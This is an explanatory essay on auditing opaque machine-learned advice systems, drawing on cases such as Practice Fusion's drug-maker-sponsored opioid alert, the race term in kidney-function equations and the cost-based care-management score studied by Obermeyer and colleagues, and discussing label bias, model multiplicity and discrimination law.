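# How to audit machine-learned advice systems whose rules cannot be read

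## Written rules and learned functions: what an outsider can read in each

An advice system is software that recommends, scores or ranks options for a person or institution that then decides or acts. For example, a clinic's record software may suggest a test to a doctor, a lender may get a score for a borrower's risk of default, and an employer may get a ranked list of applicants. All three keep the final decision, at least formally, but they often start from the system's output.

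Some advice systems run on rules that people wrote, such as "if a patient is over 50 and the record contains no bowel screening in the past ten years, show a reminder." Every recommendation from such a written-rule system follows from conditions and weights that people set down. Other systems run on a learned function, a mapping from inputs to recommendations that an optimisation procedure fits to data, with no rule written for each case. To make one, a team collects past cases, each with its inputs (a chest X-ray, say) and an answer to predict (whether a radiologist found pneumonia). A program starts from a function with many adjustable numbers, compares its outputs with the recorded answers, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. The result is a file of numbers, about 21 million of them for Resnet34, a standard image network of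 moderate size. *Social Media's Lessons for Clinical Decision Support* (2024) makes the same distinction within medicine, between decision support that applies if-then rules and decision support that relies on machine learning instead of expert knowledge.

The developer builds and updates the system. The deployer, for instance a hospital, lender or employer, uses it. The overseer checks it from outside, and may be a regulator, a court, an independent auditor, a researcher or a journalist. A bank that builds its own credit score is both developer and deployer. An overseer usually starts by suspecting a skew, meaning a systematic tilt of the recommendations towards a product, an outcome or a group, before anyone has proposed a cause. If the system uses written rules, the overseer can learn quite a lot by reading them, though less than people tend to assume.

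### A pain alert that a drug maker paid for

Tens of thousands of doctors used free software from Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, to keep patient records. Part of the company's income came from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts that popped up while a doctor had a patient's record open. One of these alerts led to the first criminal case in the United States against a vendor of health-record software. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true in return for a deferred prosecution, describes how this happened.

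From autumn 2013 Practice Fusion courted a maker of extended-release opioids. The court papers call it "Pharma Co. X"; Prictor (2022), in *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, identifies it as Purdue Pharma. Doctors had grown wary of opioids and were prescribing lower doses, which worried the drug maker. The two companies first discussed an alert that would screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but dropped that idea and built one to raise sales. A Practice Fusion account director estimated that the alert would bring the drug maker 2,777 more patients and between 8.5 and 11.3 million dollars in revenue, roughly six to eight times the cost. He told colleagues to leave these figures out of the written proposal and explain them to the client in person.

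In January 2016, the drug maker's director of online marketing asked for a box where doctors could record that they had started an extended-release opioid. The director hoped this would prompt them to reconsider the therapy later. Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, the drug maker agreed to pay $959,700, and its marketing staff then helped with the design. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved a version that named extended-release opioids as a treatment option.

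The pain alert went live in July 2016, ran until spring 2019 and fired about 230 million times. In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay 145 million dollars. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, a little over 26 million of this was a criminal fine and forfeiture. The remaining 118.6 million settled civil claims that also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and false statements the company had allegedly made to get its software certified. Those wider claims remained allegations.

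Suppose an investigator had only the alert's rules, which were short. One prompt asked the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten. Another suggested a longer pain questionnaire if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third called for a follow-up plan if the patient had scored four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire. The doctor filled in the plan from an alphabetical drop-down menu that listed opioid therapy ("short-acting, long-acting/extended release") alongside physical therapy, biofeedback and surgery.

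The investigator could compare these rules with the guideline on opioids for chronic pain that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published in March 2016, while the design work was under way. It told doctors to prefer treatments other than opioids, to start with immediate-release opioids where opioids were needed, and to reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. The menu included extended-release opioids for patients with moderate pain and for patients who had never taken an opioid. Anyone with some medical training could find these departures from the guideline by reading both texts.

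The same rules could also have an innocent explanation. A hurried team might have copied a list of treatments from a medical journal, added opioids for completeness and sorted the result alphabetically. Most of the list did come from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which carried a warning that it was not meant as instruction for treating chronic pain, and the menu contained no brand name. Evidence from outside the software ruled out the innocent explanation: the revenue model, notes from a design call that defined success as more prescriptions of the client's drugs, and an employee's complaint that the client kept returning to "Rx lift", a trade term for more prescriptions. Given this evidence, the tilt counts as an undeclared choice, a design decision that skews recommendations and that nobody discloses to the people relying on them.

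Company papers can mislead too. The contract between Practice Fusion and the drug maker said that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the drug maker's products. In December 2016, one of the drug maker's lawyers grew uneasy and the company asked for documents to review. The account director sent a set that omitted the commercial purpose. Prictor notes that it is unclear how the authorities learned of the arrangement. At least two of four large US fraud investigations into medical software vendors began with a whistle-blower. The deferred prosecution agreement required Practice Fusion to publish documents about its conduct on a website and to have an outside body approve any sponsored alert in advance.

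### A multiplier in print, and a signal nobody can point to

Practice Fusion hid its reasons. For most of two decades, by contrast, a far more widespread piece of medical software contained a tilt that its designers had published in full. Estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, is the figure doctors use to diagnose and stage kidney disease. It approximates how much fluid the kidneys filter per minute, and lower values mean worse function. Measuring the rate directly takes an infusion and carefully timed samples, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The version that a research group called CKD-EPI published in 2009 reads as follows in *Determination of the best method to estimate glomerular filtration rate*:

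$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \min(S/\kappa,\,1)^{\alpha} \times \max(S/\kappa,\,1)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.018\ [\text{if female}] \times 1.159\ [\text{if Black}]$$

*S* is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre; κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men; α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.3, the formula gives 19.2 if the laboratory records him as not Black and 22.3 if it records him as Black. In the United States, a patient can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below. Because of the last factor, one 60-year-old man could therefore begin to build up waiting time while another with identical blood results could not.

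The race multiplier in kidney function equations was a declared choice, meaning a design decision that tilts recommendations and that its makers disclose. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) trace its history in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. The 1999 MDRD equation came from a trial with 1,628 patients, whose race the study staff had assigned by skin colour, and it contained a multiplier of 1.21 for Black patients. The CKD-EPI group pooled ten studies and found that measured filtration was on average 15.9% higher in Black participants than in others of the same age, sex and creatinine level, so its equation used a multiplier of 1.159. Both groups got their numbers by regression, so the formula was fitted to data, much as an image network is. It belongs with the written rules because it has four named inputs and a few constants, and fits on one line.

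Because people could read the line, they could challenge each part of it. Mohottige and colleagues list the objections. Researchers had attributed the multiplier to greater muscle mass in Black people, based on small, badly sampled studies. One trial that supplied many of the Black participants included no people with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, and nearly half its participants had incomes under $15,000. The multiplier also performed poorly in African cohorts and in two groups of people of African descent living in Europe, which casts doubt on the idea that it captured something common to everyone whom a clinic records as Black.

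Critics and defenders of the race multiplier could all see its value and argued over it for years, but the evidence on which formula was more accurate is mixed. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* compared both versions with measured filtration in Black patients who already had reduced kidney function. The measured average was 31.8, and the formula gave 34.9 with the multiplier and 30.1 without it, so the version without it was closer. Yet *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that one research team found larger errors after race was removed, while another found that a refitted equation agreed about as well with measured values but kept a modest bias. The group's 2021 replacement keeps the old formula's structure but has new constants and no race term, and the National Kidney Foundation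 recommends it, according to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*. It gives the man in the example 20.6, whatever his race.

Someone who wonders whether a program that reads X-rays treats patients differently by race has no written race factor to look up. Image networks can predict a patient's reported race from scans. Radiologists cannot, and so they widely assumed that the question could hardly arise. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image networks to make this prediction. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and performance held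 up on images from hospitals whose data was not used in training.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it at 0.55, barely better than chance. Neither diagnoses nor breast density combined with age exceeded 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Removing bone density information from chest X-rays left the networks at about 0.95. Keeping only one of nine squares of the image made almost no difference in most cases, and some signal remained even in images shrunk to four pixels by four. The team could not name any feature of the images that explained the result.

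*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, reports the most informative experiment for an advice system. The researchers froze all but the final layer of a network trained only to find disease on chest X-rays, then trained a new final layer to predict race from what the frozen part computed. It reached 0.86. So a network can carry information about race even if its developer never supplied race or thought about it. This does not prove that the network's diagnoses depend on race, because information can be present in the intermediate computations without affecting the output. If it did affect the output, the result would be an embedded bias, a skew that nobody decided on, and a radiologist looking at the same X-ray could not notice it.

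The finding may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* repeated the test on ultrasound videos of the heart. Age and sex were easy to predict, but predictions of race were weaker, carried over poorly from one hospital to another, and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups. An older study of chest X-rays from 1,296 patients had also reached only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues tentatively attributed the gap to the way that study reused a network trained on other data. For X-rays, Gichoya and colleagues' larger study is stronger evidence because of the number of datasets it used.

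### Three kinds of opacity, and what disclosure does for each

The term "black box" covers three kinds of opacity, and openness alone does not cure all of them. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished them in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). Some systems are opaque because a company or a state keeps them secret, to protect a trade advantage, stop people gaming the rules or avoid scrutiny. Some are opaque because most people cannot read code or equations. Others are opaque because of the scale and character of the learned function itself. The fitting procedure optimises across thousands or millions of dimensions at once, and nothing in it makes the result match the steps in which people reason. Burrell's example was a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how to spot an 8 would talk about loops and strokes, but the network's internal units do not divide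 the task that way.

Disclosure overcomes secrecy if it covers the right material. Publishing the pain alert's rules would have exposed its departures from the guideline, and publishing the emails exposed the motive. When people lack the skill to interpret the material, disclosure helps only if a competent reader examines it on their behalf. The kidney formula was in print, but few patients could have worked out how the figure 1.159 affected their place in a queue. It took kidney specialists and considerable institutional pressure to start a public dispute over it.

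Disclosure does very little about opacity that comes from a system's scale and character. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks themselves and had the code, the weights and the training images. They had plenty of expertise and no trade secrets in the way, yet they still could not say what the networks were picking up. Müller (2020) writes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that a machine-learning system is typically opaque even to the expert, who may not know what pattern the system found, let alone how it found it. Outsiders get even less from a partial release, such as the recommendation code that Twitter, now X, published in 2023 without the trained weights. An overseer who asks for "the algorithm" therefore needs to know which kind of opacity is in the way, because obtaining a file of 21 million numbers may take a court order, and reading it will not answer the overseer's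 question.

### Rules that mislead and functions that answer questions

Written rules seem easier to audit than learned functions, but the difference is smaller when the auditor is examining how a system affects people rather than what its rules are.

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave more money to students who lived away from their parents, and for about a decade it used a risk profile to help choose whose address to check. Under this simple profile, students got a higher risk score if they were in vocational education instead of at university, if they were younger, and if they lived close to their parents. The profile did not use ethnicity, nationality or migration background. A reader might have questioned the criteria, but could not have worked out from them how often the agency would check students from a particular group, because that depends on who studies what and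 who lives where. *Preventing Prejudice*, published in 2024 by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, compared the profile's results with population data from Statistics Netherlands. It found that students with a non-European migration background had been placed in the high-risk categories, and selected for checks, more often than others. The Dutch government apologised that year.

The pain alert's rules also could not tell anyone how many prescriptions it would cause. Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. In its charges, *Information* (2020), the US Department of Justice estimated that the alert caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. That estimate compares two groups of doctors who may have differed in other ways, since the alert fired for patients in pain, and prosecutors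 described no adjustment for this. It is still a better guide than what the two companies told the public. According to the US Department of Justice, they presented a symposium poster reporting that the share of care plans mentioning opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. They had counted entries in care plans and left out prescriptions. The poster also reported that doctors who received the alert completed about 4,800 to 6,300 more care plans a month than doctors who did not, so a smaller share did not necessarily mean fewer patients on opioids.

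If effects matter most, and nobody can tell what they will be by reading a written rule, a learned function may be at less of a disadvantage than it seems. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, develops this idea by comparing learned functions with human decision-makers. A manager who is asked why she turned down an applicant may lie, or may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with her decision. A court cannot wipe her memory and show her the same application with one detail changed, but an overseer can run that test on a learned function thousands of times.

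Kleinberg and his co-authors add that such a system involves two programs. One scores the applicants, and the other, which they call the trainer, produces the scoring program from data. The scoring program may be unreadable, but people had to make definite choices to run the trainer, such as what it should predict and from which examples, and they can write those choices down. A manager's habits leave no comparable record, so on this view the human mind is the black box. Müller cites a related argument that critics may be holding machines to a standard of explanation that people often fail to meet.

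The argument is sound, but Kleinberg and his co-authors are explicit that the benefits are not automatic. Someone has to keep the records: the training data, the quantity the developer chose to predict, the inputs it considered, and a working copy of the function that gave the disputed advice. If the developer overwrites each version with the next, the overseer cannot test the one in dispute. The overseer also needs permission to run many queries of its own choosing on the same system that real applicants or patients face. Companies seldom grant this unprompted, so Kleinberg and his co-authors want the law to require it.

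Changing one detail also works only if the auditor can isolate that detail in the input. A job application has separate fields, so an auditor can swap a name or a postcode and leave the rest alone. A chest X-ray has no field for race, and even after the work of Gichoya and colleagues, nobody knows which pixels to alter. The overseer must instead compare results across groups of real patients, which requires a record of each patient's group. The DUO case also depended on records of group membership.

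A record of the choices also does not always reveal the reasons for them. A developer can pick a training set for the bias it will produce and write down a respectable motive, much as Practice Fusion and its client put a promise to follow the guidelines into their contract. An advice system, by definition, also leaves a person or an institution to act on its recommendations. An auditor can run the same patient's case through the software ten thousand times, but a doctor who follows the recommendation only on some days is as hard to question as the manager in Kleinberg's comparison.

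## Where a skewed recommendation can come from

Complaints about an advice system usually start out vague. A pharmacist notices that the prescribing software at three clinics keeps suggesting drug A, and suspects that somebody paid for it. This suspicion combines the question of whether the software recommends A too often with the question of why. To answer the first, an auditor has to define "too often" by specifying the version of the system, the set of patients, the standard for comparison and the margin. The auditor might ask, "Among adults with newly diagnosed high blood pressure at these clinics between January and June, did version 4.2 recommend drug A to more patients than the national guideline supports, by at least 2 in every 100?" The second question is which stage of building the system introduced the excess, and whether anyone intended it.

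Where no guideline exists, the auditor has to set the standard for judging the system. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a manual for health-care organisations, tells auditors to write down the ideal target before they work with any data. This is what the system ought to predict, given the decision it is used for. The auditor then looks for the actual target, the variable that the system does predict. In the manual's worked example, the head of a hospital team calls a piece of software a "risk engine" and says that it predicts risk. The auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts what each patient's care will cost over the next year.

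### Six points at which people choose

To build a learned system, a team first defines a target label, the quantity the model will predict. It gathers training data and decides which facts about each case to use as inputs. It usually fits several candidate models and keeps one. Somebody sets a threshold, the score at which the system makes a recommendation, and somebody may also adjust the scores after the model produces them. A skew can enter at any of these steps, whether openly, secretly or without anyone noticing.

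| Choice point | Declared choice | Undeclared choice | Embedded bias | Record that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target label | The manual tells doctors that the score predicts next year's costs | The team mixes profit into the label and calls it "patient benefit" | The team uses past prescriptions, unaware that sales visits shaped them | Label definition, the alternatives the team considered, its reasons |
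| Training data | The developer states that all cases come from three city hospitals | The developer picks clinics because they favour a sponsor's drug | The available records include few patients from one group | List of sources, data contracts, counts by clinic and group |
| Inputs | The published input list includes postcode | The team adds postcode because it reveals ethnicity | Postcode improves accuracy and nobody checks what else it carries | Date and reason for each input, test results with and without it |
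| Choice among candidate models | The developer publishes the rule it used to choose | Of two equally accurate models, the team keeps the one that favours a sponsor | The team keeps the first model that is accurate enough and tries no other | Results for every candidate, by product and by group |
| Threshold | A hospital announces that it has places for the top 3% of scores | A lender raises the cut-off in areas it wants to leave | One cut-off applies to everyone, but scores run too low for one group | History of cut-offs, who approved them, capacity figures |
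| Adjustment after the model | The screen marks an option as sponsored | Hidden code adds points to a sponsor's product | A tie-breaking rule happens to list drug A first | Code, scores before and after the adjustment, sponsor contracts |

Thresholds and adjustments are written rules, so an overseer who obtains them can read them even if the function that produces the scores is opaque. The other four take more work, and the target label often takes the most. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), drawing on work by Barocas and Selbst, gives the example of a company that wants to predict who will be a good employee. No database records that, so the company predicts who will rarely be late instead. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this label puts them at a disadvantage, even if they do the job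 better. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a real case from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The department wanted to catch benefit fraud, but its system predicted whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which could be an honest mistake. Investigators later found that the system made more errors for some groups than for others, with differences by age and disability, among other characteristics.

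A company's label definition would be the same whether it chose lateness because the data was handy or to keep immigrants out. The auditor therefore needs to know which alternatives the team considered. A crude label on its own is weak evidence of bad intentions. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct target labels, found that they make do with the data they have, adjust the label as they go, and balance its validity against predictive performance, simplicity and cost. The data scientists often admitted that the result was imperfect.

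Inputs can skew recommendations by acting as proxies. A proxy is an input or label that carries information about something else, as a postcode may about ethnicity. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* mentions a stroke model in which screening for colon cancer, sinusitis and accidental injury all helped to predict strokes. These have little to do with strokes, but they mark out people who see doctors often, so the model may work less well for people who seldom do. The harm a proxy does also depends on the label. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers corrupted the labels in several datasets to disadvantage one group. Where the remaining inputs gave strong clues to group membership, the models treated the groups more unequally as the corruption increased. In two datasets with weak clues, even the maximum corruption made no significant difference.

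### Three systems that recommend drug A to the same 600 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have a condition that doctors treat with either drug A or drug B. Let *d* be how much better A is than B for a given patient, in points on some health scale. The guideline supports A when *d* is above zero, which is true of 500 patients. B is better by less than 3 points for another 100, and by 3 points or more for the remaining 400. Three developers each build a system to advise on the choice.

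The first developer trains a function that estimates *d* accurately. After the model runs, a line of code adds 3 points to A because A's maker pays for the increase.

The second developer trains its function to predict health benefit plus 0.05 points for every dollar of profit margin, and adds nothing to the output afterward. A's margin is 60 dollars per patient higher than B's, so the function's output is *d* + 0.05 × 60, or *d* + 3.

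The third developer has no sponsor and no interest in margins. It trains its function to predict what doctors at a group of clinics prescribed. After years of visits from sales representatives for A, those doctors habitually prescribed A unless B was better by at least 3 points, and the function reproduces this habit.

All three systems follow the same rule in the end:

$$\text{recommend A if } d + 3 > 0$$

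Each recommends A to the same 600 patients, 100 more than the guideline supports. An auditor with black-box access, meaning permission to submit inputs and see outputs and nothing more, cannot find out which of the three is running. Write the systems as functions, with

$$f_1(x) = f_2(x) = f_3(x) \quad \text{for every possible patient } x$$

The auditor chooses the first test patient before seeing any output, so the choice is the same whichever of the three systems is running, and so is the answer. Each later choice can depend only on earlier answers, so the later choices and answers are the same too. If the auditor then names one of the three causes, the verdict will be the same for all three systems and wrong for two of them. Any given answer has the same probability under each explanation, so an auditor who gave each a one-in-three chance at the start should still do so after a million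 queries.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a related theorem. Whenever the known facts make one variable a proxy for a protected one, there are two decision procedures that are equivalent given those facts, and at least one of them is biased under the paper's definition. For instance, if everyone on one street belonged to an ethnic group and nobody elsewhere did, a rule that named the street and a rule that named the group would pick out the same people.

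The queries are still worth running because they show that the tilt exists, that it affects 100 patients, and that B is only slightly better for each of them. Real systems also seldom agree so perfectly. A flat bonus shifts every patient by the same amount, whereas sales visits probably swayed some doctors more than others, so an uneven tilt would suggest the third explanation. It would only be a hint, since a developer could also vary the bonus from patient to patient.

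To identify the first system, the auditor needs the code that runs after the model, or a log of scores from before and after the adjustment. Deleting the extra line of code reduces the count to 500, and a sponsorship contract explains why the line was there. In the second system, the margin appears in the definition of the training label, and retraining on the same data without it also reduces the count to 500. In the third system, the skew comes from the prescriptions in the training data, so the auditor can't remove it by deleting a line or dropping a term. The auditor needs the list of clinics that supplied the data, a comparison of their prescriptions with the guideline, and records of sales visits or payments to their doctors. Retraining on prescriptions from clinics that the sales representatives never visited should bring the count close to 500, if doctors there followed the guideline.

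Even then, as with the pain alert, the only evidence of the motive might be in emails, contracts or testimony. Two developers could pick the same heavily marketed clinics as a source of data, one for their prescribing habits and the other because they were nearby. The first made an undeclared choice and the second has an embedded bias, but their data, code and learned functions would match.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

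The best-documented real case involves a target label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems use to pick patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex needs extra nurses, appointments and coordination. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

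Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and studied its primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients scoring in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile. The researchers write that they had the system's inputs, outputs and objective, as well as data on what later happened to the patients, and that without the training data, the objective and the prediction method, outsiders "can only guess" at how a disparity arises.

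Their test was whether Black and White patients with the same score *R* were equally sick. With *H* for health, measured for instance by the number of active chronic conditions, an unbiased score would satisfy

$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

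The skew arose because the software predicted costs, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and time off work, and to patients' trust in doctors and doctors' treatment of patients. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so anyone who checked the software against cost, the label its developer had chosen, would have found almost nothing wrong.

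To estimate the scale of the problem, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models on different labels. Among the patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) mistakenly reports the simulation's 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

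Doctors corrected only a little of the skew. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each band.

The researchers contacted the developer only after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 insured patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then changed only the label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When Obermeyer and colleagues published, they were still working with the developer, without pay, on a better version.

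The central finding does not rest on one hospital, because the developer repeated the analysis at a much larger scale. The study also shows how the categories can overlap. The developer chose to predict cost, which was normal in the industry. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used tools judged them by how well they predicted cost. The tilt towards expensive patients was therefore a design decision. As far as anyone has shown, the racial skew that came with it was an embedded bias. It would be hard to call that skew accidental if a developer who knows the result keeps predicting cost.

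### What researchers have learned about labels since

After the study came out, the researchers offered other organisations free help with removing bias, according to *Research Insights*, a summary from the study's funder, NIHCM. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* grew out of work with dozens of these organisations. It separates systems that aim at the right target but miss it for some groups from systems that aim at the wrong target. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, have the right target but perform poorly in Black patients, probably because their makers calibrated them mostly on White ones. The *Playbook* reports that wrong targets are "far more common". This reflects one group's work with organisations that were not chosen at random, but it is still a reason to ask about the label early. No automated check will find a wrong target, because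 someone has to specify the right one. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise concludes that a conventional validity test would have accepted cost as a reliable measure.

Several groups have since reanalysed a partly synthetic version of the 2019 data, which the researchers released to protect patients' privacy. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) compared how much the list of selected patients depends on the label and on the exact model. When they held the label fixed and allowed any nearly optimal model, between about 1% and 2% of the selected patients could drop off the list. When they varied the mix of labels instead, the figure was nearly 5%. The choice of label also changed the share of Black patients by more than ten percentage points, but the share of cost or illness captured by the list mostly changed by less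 than five.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found that a biased label can make useful-looking inputs harmful. Their main example is a system that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have equally long arrest records but one lives where police patrol heavily, that person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. Using neighbourhood as an input therefore makes the system better at predicting arrests but may make it worse at predicting crime. In general, the developer should drop an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it rises with the label and falls with the outcome people care about, or the reverse.

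The same team then trained two models on the hospital data to predict costs, one using all 150 inputs and the other only the 128 that described current health. The model with 128 inputs found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients, at every programme size the team tried. The rule is hard to use because the true outcome is usually missing from the data, so the developer has to assume how an input relates to it.

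Experiments with university admissions show why even a known label problem may not settle the cause. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as correct. They then raised men's scores by an average of *b* points, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained models on the altered scores without including gender as an input. Finally, they rewrote each application to read as a man's and as a woman's and compared the model's two scores. Their estimate of the gap in favour of men works out as

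$$\text{gap} = -0.64 + 2b \times 0.91$$

The 0.91 measures how strongly the rewriting changed the application's apparent gender in the numerical form the model received. If no trace of gender had remained, the value would have been zero and the model would not have picked up the injected bias. With *b* = 1, the man's version scores about 1.2 points higher.

The −0.64 is more surprising. It is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a model trained on the unaltered scores would have favoured women. Isley and colleagues think the numerical form of the applications left out some relevant qualities that differ on average between men and women, so the model used signs of gender in their place. They say missing information about job-relevant qualities could also explain why Amazon's abandoned hiring tool marked down CVs containing terms like "women's", although most people blame biased hiring records.

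Coston has proposed a statistical test for whether a system is predicting the wrong target. It checks whether the system's error in predicting the outcomes people want is reliably smaller than its error in predicting something it should not be predicting, such as race. In an admissions example, the system passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive because the test may miss a real difference, and a pass applies only to the forbidden quantity the tester thought to check.

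### Equally accurate models that turn down different people

Even when the label and the data are fixed, the fitting procedure can produce many equally accurate models. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose two models each assess the same 100 loan applicants, 50 from group X and 50 from group Y. Each model is right about 80 of them and wrongly turns down 20 reliable borrowers. The first turns down 10 reliable borrowers from each group, while the second turns down 18 from X and 2 from Y. A developer who compares only the models' accuracy will not see that the second model's mistakes fall mostly on group X.

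*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that equally accurate models with different effects on groups are common and arise naturally during development. Finding the least discriminatory one is hard, but with some effort a developer can almost certainly find one that discriminates less than the model it started with. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cautions that developers compare models on a limited set of labelled cases, so they can only estimate where two models will disagree. Models that perform equally well in testing may also perform differently in use.

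Multiplicity affects individuals as well as groups. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) describes a person who would reoffend according to one model but not according to at least two competing models. It found that the share of people with such conflicting predictions can differ markedly between protected groups. Using a second criterion to choose among the models does not always help. In one case, 102 models came within 1% of the best on the second criterion too. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) notes that teams typically deploy one model without considering the others, which exposes some patients to arbitrary predictions. It recommends combining several models and having the system abstain when they disagree. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues worry that if one system dominates many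 settings, a person could face the same arbitrary rejection from one employer or lender after another.

Not every prediction is arbitrary. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the top 10% of patients in the hospital data, more than half of the list stayed the same whichever mix of labels they used. An auditor can use this kind of comparison to find the people whose treatment depends on which model the developer happened to keep.

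Multiplicity also affects whether a skew counts as a choice. A developer that trains only one model may have ended up with an unfavourable one by chance, perhaps because of the random numbers that started the fitting. But once its staff have seen that two models are equally accurate and one turns down far fewer people from group X, keeping the other is a choice. If they do not disclose it, it is an undeclared choice, even though nobody added a bonus or tampered with the data. The auditor should therefore ask the developer for the results of the rejected models as well as the one it chose. A developer that never compared models has no evidence for the defence that no better one was available.

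### Whether the cause matters

Some people argue that an overseer should not spend much time on causes. A patient who misses out on extra care is no better off because the skew was an accident. Parts of discrimination law work on this basis. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a claimant can point to differences in selection rates without proving that anyone intended them. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the acceptance rate for any group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If 25% of women get offers, at least 20% of men should. Lenders calculate a similar ratio, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026). An overseer can calculate these ratios from outputs and group records, without looking inside the model. The drug A example strengthens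 the case for such rules, because if an overseer had to prove the cause before acting, a developer could protect itself by offering only black-box access.

Other rules, such as the ban on disparate treatment, depend on how a decision was made. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Developers usually guard against it by leaving the characteristic out of the inputs, but *Now You See Me Now You Don't* points out that this does not deal with proxies. The cost-predicting software left out race and was still skewed.

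Finding the cause of a skewed recommendation matters because the repair depends on it. If a group is missing from the training data, the developer needs more data about that group. If the label is wrong, more data of the same kind will only help the system predict the wrong thing more accurately. Balancing the outputs without knowing the cause can also do harm. Isley and colleagues warn that one standard method for removing gender from a model's inputs makes average scores equal across groups, which can penalise qualified applicants if the groups differ in relevant ways. Coston adds that a system with the wrong target may pass a fairness test and still need a new design. Kusner and Loftus hold that people can correct discrimination only by uncovering its true causes, though they admit that many causal explanations can fit one dataset and that choosing between them takes experiments and expert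 knowledge.

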